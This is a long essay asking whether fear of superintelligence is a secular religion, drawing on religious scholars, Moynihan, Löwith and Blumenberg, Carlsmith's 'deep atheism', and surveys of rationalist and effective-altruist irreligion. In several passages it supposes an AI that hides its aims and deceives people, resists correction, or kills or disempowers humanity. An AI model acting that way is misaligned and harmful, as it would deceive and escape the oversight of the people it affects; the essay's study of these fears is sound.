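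Creating a "secular religion" was once a respectable ambition. Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, recalls in SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped in 1904 that it would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to take over religion's authority in matters of state and sex. Torres uses the phrase "secular religion" to arouse suspicion, as if the believers were passing off a faith as science. Van Geuns thinks that trying to rescue people from being duped usually hides more than it reveals. She calls "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign that some people expect a better age to replace the present one. All her examples are optimists, among them Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, so her essay is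 of little help in understanding people who expect the worst.

### The parallels, one at a time

The standard comparison of content comes from the scholar of religion Robert Geraci. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robotics and AI. The believers he describes are frustrated by the limits of the body. They look forward to a virtual world where people have moved their minds into machines and never die, because a machine can copy them endlessly.

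All of these are hopes. In a later book, Geraci distinguishes apocalyptic stories from eschatological ones, which matters for anyone who wants to apply his work to fear. Ancient apocalyptic believers thought that evil was winning, but *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* calls them "fundamentally optimistic" because they expected a better world to follow this one. Geraci says that a Hollywood film in which everything simply ends is "eschatological", and that it is wrong to call it apocalyptic. By that standard, the forecast that a superintelligence will kill everyone is not apocalyptic either. It also lacks the war between good and evil that Geraci finds in the ancient texts, since the AI that turns people into paperclips bears them no malice.

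Ruby Thelot's comparison in Just Tech is explicitly about doom, but it also includes hopes. Her template for stories of the end has a corrupt world, a prophetic warning, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue from above and a utopia. In her AI version, the world is corrupt because human bodies are flawed, the prophecy is that technology will free us from them, and the utopia is an age of abundance and digital life. Ray Kurzweil believes those things. Someone who only expects a superintelligence to kill us believes in the threat and perhaps the tribulation. A few people, including Yudkowsky, hold both sets of beliefs, and the full template may fit them. For others, Thelot takes the beginning and end of the story from people who disagree with them.

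She also writes that in both the Christian and the AI narrative the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". But AI risk advocates campaign to prevent the cataclysm, so they can't think it inevitable, and they don't think human extinction is a step towards anything good.

Of the individual parallels with religion, the all-powerful being is the one most clearly shared by people who hope for superintelligence and people who fear it. Both groups expect a mind far beyond ours that could do more or less what it liked with us. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church for it, called it a god, while Thelot likens it to the Antichrist because it might deceive and persuade people while hiding its real aims. Since the same machine can be compared to either God or his enemy, the comparison captures little beyond how powerful the machine would be. The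 fourth premise is about whether it would be that powerful.

A day of judgment is harder to find in the beliefs of people who fear superintelligence. A judgment needs a judge and a verdict that depends on how people have behaved. The paperclip AI would kill people regardless of their behavior, including both Yudkowsky and those who ignored his warnings.

One exception, which critics understandably like, is Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it, because it could have done more good by existing sooner. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls this "AI hell". Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea on the site because, he said, it had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*,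 by Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, traces the idea's debt to older religious arguments, such as Blaise Pascal's that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are infinite. She thinks the way people came to expect a being with its own purposes is an example of "implicit religion", meaning something religious in people who would not call it that.

She is probably right about the people who lost sleep over it. But the Basilisk threatens those who *don't* build superintelligence, so anyone who took it seriously would have a reason to speed AI up, and the best-known AI risk advocate tried to suppress it. Epstein considers the Basilisk a larger and more influential community of belief than Levandowski's church, but he gives no number of believers and acknowledges that many people who imagine such scenarios may not be serious.

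Hopes of salvation and immortality are found mainly among people who are optimistic about superintelligence. Singler and Torres both compare the singularity with the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen up to heaven. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) describes a technological version in which superintelligence takes the place of God and people escape the body by uploading their minds or merging with AI. Kurzweil expects to merge with it, and Epstein reports that he takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day to live long enough to do so. The theologian William Grassie, whom CTNS quotes, calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". Critics can easily argue that these hopes resemble religion. Some AI risk advocates also hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would one day cure death, but none of the four premises depends on that. Someone who expects to die at eighty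 and wants their grandchildren to outlive them has enough reason to care about extinction.

Both sides have prophets, if a prophet is someone others follow because of what he says about the future. Epstein describes Yudkowsky as "a kind of prophetic hero" to several groups of rationalists, while the historian Nils Gilman gives Altman and Amodei the same role and describes Elon Musk as a deity. But a biblical prophet's authority comes from God, and his hearers can't check his message, whereas Yudkowsky gives long arguments that readers can evaluate. Some of his readers may defer to him anyway, which would be a fair criticism of them.

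Scripture is the weakest parallel. On the hopeful side, van Geuns likens Andreessen's manifesto, which repeats "we believe", to a creed. On the fearful side, LessWrong has the Sequences, a long series of Yudkowsky's early essays that newcomers are supposed to read. Members quote the essays but also criticize them, and Yudkowsky has disowned much of what he wrote before them.

### All or nothing

Some writers are struck more by the two extreme endings people imagine for AI than by any single parallel with religion. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) interviews Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* and a religious man, who says people expect AI to bring either immortality or extinction. Kelly finds it "kind of silly" that they leave out everything in between, and he expects things to get better slowly and unevenly, with new problems at every step. Singler similarly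 asks why we keep describing the future of AI as either salvation or annihilation.

One explanation for the focus on extreme outcomes is that religious habits of thought lead us to expect a final verdict. But people also talk about the extremes because they matter most. During the Cold War, people sensibly talked more about nuclear war than about the likelier outcome, in which nothing much happened. Kelly's remark is a good objection to anyone who thinks the middle outcomes are impossible, but not to an advocate who thinks they are likely and still worries about the worst outcome.

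Gilman draws on Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", which means using human effort to bring about the last judgment within history. Gilman thinks this diagnosis fits both those who hope for superintelligence and those who fear it, since in both cases a small caste of initiates believes it is overseeing a process that will soon bring that judgment. This describes some heads of AI companies fairly well, but not people who want governments to forbid the process, because they are trying to prevent such an end.

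The Hebrew prophets are a closer match for AI risk advocates than the Book of Revelation is. Geraci distinguishes prophetic oracles, such as Isaiah's, from the apocalypses that came centuries later. Singler points out that prophets used prophecies of doom to criticize how people were behaving at the time, as well as to predict, and she thinks AI doomsday stories can work in the same way. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would overthrow their city in forty days. They repented, and God spared it. AI risk advocates hope for roughly the same outcome, in which people heed the warning and the predicted disaster does not happen.

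Many religious people also think we should listen to warnings about AI. In September 2026 Singler debated with Steven Croft, the former Bishop of Oxford, at a Religion Media Centre event in Britain. The Korea Daily reports that Singler saw the issue as how we choose to describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Croft, who had dealt with AI in the House of Lords, answered that we must take the risks far more seriously, whatever religious language people use about them. *Religion news 25 September 2026* (Peacock, 2026) led with Croft's complaint that politicians have failed to keep pace with AI. Most of his examples came from warfare, healthcare and education, so he was hardly endorsing the forecast of extinction. But a bishop should be able to recognise apocalyptic thinking, and Croft did not think the resemblance settled whether the risks were real.

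### Where the ideas came from

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan has made the most careful attempt to determine whether concern about superintelligence descends from religion, in his February 2024 essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He was then a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was not trying to discredit the people who worry about AI. He regards the likeness to old prophecies of the end of the world as true but trite, since many cultures have such prophecies. He focuses on a more specifically Christian conviction that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is coming, and that its arrival endangers everything human.

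Moynihan begins with the Greek words *teleios* (perfect), *telos* (end) and the related *teleute* (finishing or dying). Neoplatonist philosophers drew on the connection between these words to argue that the mind can become perfect only by losing everything that makes it a particular mind. Christian theologians then applied this doctrine to history as a whole. Moynihan argues that ever since, some people have dreaded the climax of history and others have wanted to hasten it. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, by contrast, believed that God's power is beyond all moral restraint, so they tried to become godlike by throwing off restraint themselves. Moynihan calls them the accelerationists of their day. A much later example is the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who came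 to believe that technology was joining the Earth into a single brain. He wrote that its completion would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

The comparison most relevant to AI risk concerns omnipotence. Some medieval philosophers held that everything in the cosmos has a reason for being as it is. Theologians of the Ashʿarite school in Islam, and later Franciscans such as William of Ockham, objected that this limited God's freedom to do otherwise. So they distinguished God's "ordered" power, which covers what he has chosen to do, from his "absolute" power, which covers everything he could have done. Absolute power includes far more possibilities, many of them horrible. Moynihan likens this to the distinction researchers make between "aligned" superintelligences, which share human values, and the vast range of possible ones that do not.

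The likeness Moynihan finds between Franciscan discussions of God's power and modern concern about superintelligence is remarkable, and it extends further than he takes it. A theologian who has seen how much God could do can rely only on God's goodness. According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind of any power could have almost any goal, so we can't rely on a superintelligence being good. But the likeness doesn't show that the modern idea came from theology, because the two could have arisen independently. Anyone who thinks hard about an agent that can do nearly anything will soon ask what governs its will, whether or not they have heard of Ockham. Moynihan doesn't trace the idea from the Franciscans to the people who first wrote about AI risk.

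He relies instead on a more persuasive general point. Every generation inherits part of its view of the world, and Christianity did more than anything else to shape Europe's, so some of it has surely stayed with people who no longer believe. Singler's work supports him. She told Farsight that in Europe and North America, a Protestant and Western European sensibility does much to shape how people come to see AI as a god, while some people in India fit AI into the Hindu cycle of ages. Culture evidently affects how people picture a superintelligence. If it also affects how likely they think one is to escape control, people raised outside Christianity should find the four premises less convincing. Checking whether they do would be a better way to test whether the concern descends from Christianity than listing similarities between the two.

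Even if concern about superintelligence does descend from religious ideas, it is a further question what follows from that. Philosophers have had a similar argument about the idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian eschatology. Christians had expected history to move towards a final redemption, and modern people kept the idea of that movement without God. Löwith thought this made progress an illegitimate idea, because the modern age claimed to rely on its own reasons but had taken its central belief from the faith it rejected.

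Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had its own grounds and was not taken from Christianity. In his account, the end of the world kept failing to arrive, and as people stopped waiting for it they began to see history as something they made themselves, through discoveries that added up. But Christianity had also taught people to expect an answer to the question of where history as a whole is going, and they still wanted one after they had stopped accepting the Christian answer. So they turned a modest and reasonable belief, that knowledge accumulates, into a promise about the destiny of mankind, which it could not support. Blumenberg used the word "reoccupation" for this process, in which a new idea moves into a position that an old one has left empty. In his view, if progress then promises too much, Christianity is to blame because it created the expectation.

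Moynihan's best example is Bertrand Russell, a convinced atheist who wrote with great self-pity about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan says that people can feel cheated of an inheritance only if part of them still thinks they deserved it.

Blumenberg's account is more useful than Löwith's for judging AI risk advocates, because it does not condemn all their beliefs at once. Some of these beliefs are modest, for instance that an AI with the wrong goals might resist correction. That claim has its own grounds, good or bad. Other beliefs, which some advocates hold, look much more like answers to an old question. Moynihan singles out the hope that an aligned superintelligence would know more or less everything, end disagreement and bring history to a happy close. He is also suspicious of the ambition to fill the universe with minds. Theists once thought that God had already filled it,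 because a full cosmos was better than an empty one. Astronomers have found nobody out there, so filling it has become a human project. Near certainty of doom might also belong here, since it offers a final answer, though a person can reach it simply by finding the arguments very strong.

Karl Löwith's *Meaning in History* argues that the modern belief in progress descends from Christian eschatology. Accelerationists who dismiss concern about superintelligence on the grounds that it has the same origin therefore undermine their own position, which relies heavily on a belief in progress.

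Moynihan also distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. In a 2020 history of the idea of human extinction, he argued that the idea is modern and quite different from the religious end of the world. An apocalypse completes the moral order, because the wicked get what they deserve, the faithful are proved right, and history turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction, which he calls "only the ending of sense", would end that order by removing the only creatures we know of that have one, while the physical universe carried on.

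Fear of AI is an odd substitute for a lost faith. Christians who expect the last judgment expect to be there and to see justice done. If AI causes human extinction, the people who predicted it will die too, and nobody will be left to acknowledge that they were right. Any comfort the belief offers has to come from working to prevent the disaster.

Moynihan now thinks that the end of his own book, where he wrote about the possible triumph of intellect over nature, may also have stretched a sensible idea to meet a religious need. But he writes that "the risks are very real", and he wants people to notice the religious inheritance so that it doesn't distort how they deal with those risks. He would like them to aim for a world that is "survivable rather than solved".

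### An asteroid and a church

Suppose that astronomers find an asteroid with one chance in twenty of hitting the Earth in 2040. The story has a danger from the heavens, a few people who saw it first, a warning that nobody wants to hear, and a rescue that depends on people with special knowledge. Thelot illustrates one stage of her template with an approaching asteroid, and the next with scientists who divert it at the last second. The forecast could also serve the function of a religion, since a lonely engineer might find friends and a purpose on the deflection project. It would have a religious line of descent too, because people read comets as messages from God long before anyone computed an orbit. Concern about the asteroid would therefore pass all three tests, but the chance of an impact would still be one in twenty.

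A critic can fairly answer that astronomers in different countries can compute an asteroid's orbit and get the same result, whereas nobody can compute what a superintelligence would do. This large difference in evidence may justify much more doubt about AI than about asteroids. But it is a reason to doubt the four premises, rather than a reason to call the concern a religion.

A church that worships AI is the opposite case. Levandowski, a former Google engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, registered one, Way of the Future, with the American tax authorities. The filing, which Epstein quotes, gives the church's purpose as the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that if something is a billion times smarter than the smartest human, there is nothing to call it but a god. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds,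 more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In 2023 he announced that he was starting again with, he said, a couple of thousand people.

Levandowski's church has the strongest claim to being a religion of anything in the world of AI, although Schilbrack might still not count it as one because engineers would have to build its god. Epstein says the church grew up around the fear of an all-powerful machine, but Levandowski's own words suggest hope, since he speaks of something that could see and know everything and "maybe help us and guide us". Theta Noir, an artists' collective that the Church Times describes, wants people to meet advanced AI with wonder and awe. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. He is still religious, so he doesn't need a substitute for religion.

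AI risk advocates would see such congregations as another danger, since people who worship a machine are unlikely to switch it off. Some Christians have a much older concern, that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine, as the prophets said idol worshippers did. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, religionprof (2026) worries about this more than about AI rebelling.

Even here, filing the paperwork for a church has no bearing on whether Levandowski is right that engineers will build something a billion times smarter than we are. People who worshipped the sun were right about how much depended on it, even though they were wrong to think it wanted something from them.

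## Whether atheism or nihilism explains the concern

Someone who attributes the fear of AI to atheism may mean that atheism caused the fear, or that the argument for it needs atheism as a premise. An engineer might distrust a certain type of bridge because her father died when one fell. His death explains why she looked into it, but her calculations don't depend on it, and a colleague who had no such loss can check them. If atheism is only a cause, it likewise helps explain why the advocates are worried but doesn't affect whether their argument is sound, whereas if it is a premise, every believer has a reason to reject their conclusion.

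The most thorough treatment of the question is *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024) by Joe Carlsmith, who shares the concern about AI and worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote it. The essay gave the outlook the name "deep atheism".

### Deep atheism

Carlsmith begins with Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears and was killed and eaten by one. Werner Herzog, who made a film about him, thought Treadwell had failed to take seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". Carlsmith finds Herzog's mistrust of Nature in Yudkowsky and in the rationalists who learned from him, and calls it deep atheism.

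Shallow atheism is the ordinary kind, which denies that a perfect God made the world. The usual argument for it is from suffering, and Carlsmith thinks the argument is simpler when it is about animals than when it is about people. Deer did not have to burn in forest fires millions of years ago for anyone to be free, whereas God may have had to allow human cruelty to give us freedom.

The rationalists also believe that people should try to see things as they are, not as they wish them to be. This rule doesn't lead to gloom by itself. Someone who follows it could be reassured to find that her parents are sane and her government is competent.

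The gloom comes from what one expects of the world before looking at it. If a perfect God is the source of everything, then whatever exists must be good, even if we can't see how. Without God there is no such guarantee. Carlsmith compares this to shaking a box of sand. If you like only sandcastles, you shouldn't expect to find one when you open the lid, because sand can lie in a heap in vastly more ways than it can form a castle. You shouldn't expect anything horrible either. Most likely the sand will be nothing in particular, which rationalists call "paperclips". Carlsmith admits that this argument is loose and that the result depends on what you value. Someone who wants only that the sand not suffer, for example, would be satisfied with almost any arrangement.

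The last stage is distrust of intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is very powerful, but he doesn't trust it to choose its own aims. This is the orthogonality thesis again, reached from a different starting point.

Moral realists, who think some things are right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels about them, may disagree. If reason can discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, a clever enough AI might work out that it ought to stop making paperclips. Carlsmith suspects that this hope is a remnant of theism, with the Good in place of God. But he notes that few realists are confident enough to tell developers they can skip training an AI to behave. An AI might know what is right and not care, much as people agree that they should give more to charity and then don't. A realist who accepts this has as much reason to worry as Yudkowsky does.

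These stages help explain Yudkowsky's change of mind. When he was sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, he was presumably already an unbeliever, since he took care to describe the singularity as natural and non-mystical. In Carlsmith's terms, he had stopped trusting God but still trusted intelligence, and later he stopped trusting intelligence too. His disbelief in God was compatible with both wanting to hurry superintelligence and wanting to ban it, so it can't explain why he went from one to the other.

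Atheism may still have been a remote cause. Yudkowsky's parents were Orthodox Jews, and he has written that rejecting their religion "broke my core emotional trust in the sanity of the people around me". He thinks nobody starts to grow as a rationalist until that trust breaks. According to Carlsmith, many early rationalists learned their core lessons from disagreeing with theists, often including their parents and their own childhood selves. This is better evidence for a causal link than anything the critics offer. A boy who decides that his family is wrong about religion may later find it easy to believe that experts are wrong too. But Yudkowsky took from the experience a habit of suspicion, especially towards comforting ideas, rather than the emptiness that critics say belief in AI doom filled.

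### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith sympathises with much of this outlook but has doubts about how far the distrust goes. In a later essay in the series, he calls himself a shallow atheist and a sceptic about moral realism.

Yudkowsky does trust human values. He thinks that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth, because value is "fragile". An AI that got everything right but left out boredom might give us one perfect experience, repeated forever. More generally, two sets of values can agree on everyday choices but diverge when someone very powerful pursues each to the limit. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such values to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map.

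In the sequel, *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply between one person and another. Some of his friends would be content to spend eternity in a machine that fed them ideal experiences. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost everything, so by his standard these friends would be as dangerous as the paperclip AI if they had the power. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure would pose the same danger to each other. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that a person can trust only themselves as they are right now, because a book they read tomorrow might change them.

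Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks plenty of people would do a decent job of shaping the future. But if small differences between people matter less than the theory implies, small errors in an AI's values may matter less too, and an AI with roughly the right goals might be good enough. This is a substantial concession from someone on the advocates' side. It concerns the third premise of their case, that present methods don't reliably give an AI the right goals.

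He also worries about what the outlook does to people. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith said that someone who trusts nothing beyond their own control will want to control everything, and that we are usually right to be frightened of people like that. People have long experience of living beside others whose values they don't share without interfering in their lives, and Carlsmith wants those who think about AI to draw on it. But he warned the students against concluding that deep atheism is false, or that the danger isn't real, just because someone could use it to justify something frightening.

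Stafiniak (2026), in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay he wrote with Anthropic's model Claude, rejects the outlook's premise that goodness and reality are separate if there is no God. In his view, any being that can understand itself as one perspective among others can discover moral truths by reflecting on what that involves. He then poses a dilemma for the idea that value is fragile. If human beings would come to agree after reflecting for long enough, then the Aztec priests who sacrificed children and the social democrats of Scandinavia would end up with the same values, and value must be very robust. If they wouldn't, there is no single thing called "human values" for an AI to miss.

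Neither half of the dilemma offers much reassurance about superintelligence. Aztecs and Scandinavians might converge because they have the same kind of brain and childhood, and an AI has neither. Even if people would never agree about the best future, nearly all the futures they want may still include living people, so an AI could produce a future that nobody wants. Stafiniak has given up deep atheism, but he still grants that a powerful optimiser could pursue any goal, and he fears an AI that permanently locks in monstrous values.

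### Whether the argument needs atheism

Carlsmith told the Stanford students that religious people can also object to AI killing everyone. He added that solipsists can too, because they might mind being killed themselves even though they don't believe other people exist.

Atheism removes a source of comfort about extinction, because someone who believes that God governs history may expect him to stop anything that would end it. A Christian who thinks there must be people on Earth when Christ returns has a more specific reason not to worry about extinction. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that answers people who dismiss AI risk advocates as doomsday prophets, reports often hearing this dismissal from people with some religious faith. The commenter suspects that they assume, perhaps unconsciously, that nothing truly bad can happen unless it is "supposed" to.

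Others in the discussion reply that if God would want to stop a catastrophe, believers have a duty to try to stop it themselves. One participant imagines God intervening by making the AI crash after it has killed 2³¹ people, a little over two billion. Humanity would survive, but building the AI would still have been terrible. AI risk advocates also fear that AI could permanently disempower people without killing them, which a promise that humanity will survive doesn't rule out.

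Some kinds of theism even provide a model of the danger. C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart both blame fallen angels for some of the suffering in nature. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Lewis finds it reasonable to suppose that "some mighty created power had already been at work for ill" before human beings appeared. The devil of Christian tradition is cleverer than any of us and knows exactly what God wants. A person who believes in him already accepts that great intelligence does not guarantee goodness, which is the second premise of the case for AI risk. (The devil chose to rebel, whereas an AI would get its goals from training, but the people in its way might not notice the difference.)

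Religious faith is compatible with alarm about AI. The former bishop Steven Croft has warned about it, and Pope Leo XIV has called for it to be regulated. These examples are not evidence that many believers expect AI to cause extinction.

The case for AI risk depends on one assumption that touches on religion, which is that God will not intervene to save humanity. Atheists already believe this, while religious believers have to decide how far to rely on divine rescue. Most believers have presumably settled that question for other dangers, since they lock their doors and vaccinate their children.

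### What the surveys show

Critics are right that most people in the communities where these arguments developed are not religious. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, had answers from 3,567 effective altruists. LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results* had only about 183 answers on religion. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers 5,975 readers of Alexander's blog, which is popular with rationalists. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares those readers with American adults in a long-running survey, though its author calls the analysis rough. PRRI (2026), which polls Americans about religion, gives a second national figure.

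| Group | Year | Atheist, agnostic or without a religion |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong members | 2022 | 91% |
| Effective altruists | 2022 | 80% |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | 2025 | 77% |
| American adults, General Social Survey | 2024 | 27% |
| American adults, PRRI | 2025 | 28% |

The figures also support the idea that these people lost a religion, though they don't show that they missed it. Only 23% of the blog's readers came from a background with no religion or one outside the main categories. Since 77% are non-religious now, more than half of all the readers must have left the religion they came from. The same calculation for American adults gives a minimum of 7%. On LessWrong, about 55% of respondents described their families as theist, and under 5% called themselves committed theists.

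But American adults are a poor comparison. The blog's readers are 88% male, about twelve years younger on average, and more than three times as likely to have a graduate or professional degree. Critics would need to compare the readers with scientists and programmers who know the arguments and aren't worried. If Silicon Valley is as secular as Shyam Sankar of Palantir suggests, unbelief is common both among people who want to stop AI and among people building it as fast as they can, so it doesn't explain why they differ.

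Many unbelievers aren't worried about AI risk. Among the blog's readers, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 22% were neutral, and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. Since 77% of readers were non-religious and only 43% were worried, at least 34% were non-religious and either neutral or not worried. That is at least 44% of the non-religious readers. In 2024, AE Studio, which does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk.

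Many religious Americans worry about AI. In the General Social Survey, 68% of respondents were at least somewhat worried that it would take over many jobs, and 73% had a religion, so at least four in ten were both religious and worried. However, worrying about job losses is very different from worrying about extinction.

A survey of AI researchers that compared each person's religion with their estimate of the danger from AI would help most. Neither Sleegers and Moss nor *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* makes that comparison, even for effective altruists or rationalists in general. Alexander has released the answers of about 5,500 of his readers, who were asked both questions, so anyone could start with a simple comparison of those answers.

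If unbelievers turned out to be more worried, the reason could be that unbelief makes people fearful or, as the reader of *Memetic Judo #1* suspected, that belief makes them calm. In the second case, the believers' calm would need explaining. A third possibility is that people met the argument on forums that atheists founded. A gradual national loss of faith is a poor explanation for the sudden alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026. PRRI found that the share of Americans without a religious affiliation rose from 21% in 2013 to 28%, but had stopped growing by 2025.

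### Three meanings of nihilism

A moral nihilist thinks nothing is right or wrong, and an existential nihilist thinks life has no meaning. People also use "nihilist" loosely for someone who doesn't care whether humanity survives. A person can hold any one of these views without the others.

Deep atheism comes closest to moral nihilism because it includes the claim that what is valuable depends on what the valuer cares about, so an AI that prefers paperclips to people isn't making a mistake. One reader thanked Carlsmith for the term because they had been calling the outlook nihilism. But a deep atheist objects to the AI killing everyone for the sake of everything he cares about, while a moral nihilist thinks there is nothing to object to. Similarly, money has value only because people treat it as valuable, but it still matters if you lose yours.

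Some theists and moral realists find this too flimsy. Without God or objective values, they say, everything is permitted. Carlsmith answers that they argue for their view by pointing to how horrible it would be if it were false, which should make us trust their reasoning less. His answer is fair but limited, since critics could reply that they were describing the advocates' morality, not trying to prove their own. The description still doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wrote after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen that if any mind had permitted the death, "I would not hesitate to call it evil."

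An existential nihilist could have agreed with everything Carlsmith heard at his first rationalist winter solstice event, but would have had no reason to care how things turned out. The theme of the annual event is a universe that is "often cold and uncaring". Carlsmith went just after Donald Trump's election, and was grateful that the speakers offered no false comfort and told the audience that things might not turn out all right.

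In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith calls his own form of deep atheism "humanism" and pictures it as people tending a campfire in the dark. One of his models is Prior Walter, who is dying of AIDS in Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*. When the angels in heaven try to persuade Prior that death would be a mercy, he tells them "I want more life." The play has a God as well as angels, and Carlsmith isn't sure that humanism requires atheism.

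The charge of indifference to human survival fits Yudkowsky worst of all. At seventeen he wrote that he had "had it with a death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day". Émile Torres objects more persuasively that transhumanists like Yudkowsky would let our species give way to something else, such as minds running on computers, and that this would be extinction too. Ozy Brennan disagrees, and told Religion News Service that Torres is free to believe that an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would not be Brennan. Their dispute is about what it takes for a person to survive, and someone who is mistaken about that may bring about a disaster without being indifferent to it.

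The early website of effective accelerationism disclaimed affinity for biological humans "or even the human mind structure", which an upload is meant to keep. Its stated aim was "to preserve the light of technocapital". Taken at face value, that is indifference to human survival, which is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's horror of a future without human values. One old website can't represent every accelerationist. Guillaume Verdon, a leading proponent, says that the real existential threat is failing to accelerate, so he evidently wants something to survive.

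Carlsmith gives critics a stronger argument than their usual ones. Anyone who cares only about how matter is arranged will, given enough power, find a better use for our atoms. This is true of both the paperclip AI and a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. That utilitarian might sincerely fear the paperclip AI and still be willing to replace humanity with something happier. This is a serious criticism of some ideas that circulate among effective altruists, but "nihilism" is an odd name for the problem, since the utilitarian cares so much about an abstract good that they forget about people.

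### Fatalism

The accusation of nihilism is most plausible against people who think doom is nearly certain. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%. Someone who believed that might well stop saving for old age, decide against having children and lose interest in politics. They would then live much as a nihilist does, even if they thought life was full of meaning.

Pessimism is certainly common among people who work on the problem. AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, and found that they generally did not think their field was on track to solve alignment. But roughly two-thirds of them seemed to support pausing or slowing AI, which would be pointless if they thought nothing could help. (Anyone who had despaired completely had probably left the field by then, so the survey can't tell us how many fatalists there are.)

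Yudkowsky is as pessimistic as almost anyone, yet after the attack on Sam Altman's home he insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", according to Religion News Service. He is nearly certain of extinction *if* someone builds a superintelligence, which isn't fatalism because the condition can be prevented. Yampolskiy's figure has no such condition, but even he leaves a one per cent chance of survival, which for eight billion people is an expected eighty million lives.

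Religious believers can be fatalists too. In the discussion of *Memetic Judo #1*, someone describes some religious people as "nihilistic in essence". These people expect God to save the good in the next life, so they care less whether anyone survives in this life.

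## Whether a need for moral purpose explains the concern

Most people want their lives to matter, and AI risk advocates probably do too. This need explains their fear only if it affects who becomes afraid. If the explanation is right, then among people who read the same arguments about AI, those who already had a strong need for purpose, or who had lost a faith, should be more likely than the others to end up worried. If they are not, the explanation is wrong, even if the worried readers often talk about meaning.

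For a need for moral purpose to explain concern about AI, the need has to come before the concern, because anyone who becomes convinced that everybody may die will probably soon feel some sense of purpose. The people being compared also have to have seen the same arguments, because people looking for a cause join groups, and some of those groups talk a lot about AI.

### Testimony and guesswork

Émile Torres gives the frankest testimony, saying that transhumanism filled a "religion-shaped hole". According to Religion News Service, Torres was writing about AI and the future of civilisation in the early 2010s alongside some of the best-known transhumanists. The need clearly came first in this case, but it led Torres to a hopeful creed. Torres is now an "ardent apostate" who has lost that creed's consolation but still expects the race to build superintelligence to end in human extinction. A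 critic could say that fighting the transhumanists is Torres's new purpose. If so, the same need explains both joining the movement and leaving it, and can't be used to predict which a given person will do.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, is a better fit. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long essay against the rationalists, reports that Arnold grew up between Catholicism and atheism, found the movement as a young adult, and felt that it "radically expanded" his capacity for sacred feeling. In 2011 he tried out a midwinter holiday on nineteen friends in a New York apartment, and it grew into the rationalists' annual solstice events. He describes his role in the community as that of a "village priest". By 2025 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%. That December, nearly five hundred people came to a music hall in Berkeley for an evening with a band and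 a choir of twenty-eight. At the evening's darkest point, Arnold told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it."

Arnold had found meaning among the rationalists long before that evening, which fits the explanation. But he had also spent fourteen years among people who constantly argue about AI, and his life would look the same if a need for meaning had brought him in and the arguments had then persuaded him. The forecast also did little to help his holiday. He had first imagined a broad humanist festival, and he came to worry that the ritual could not help people think about extinction in a healthy way. The 2025 event included an aftercare gathering around a firepit. People should not need aftercare for a belief they hold for comfort, although a painful belief can still give them plenty to do.

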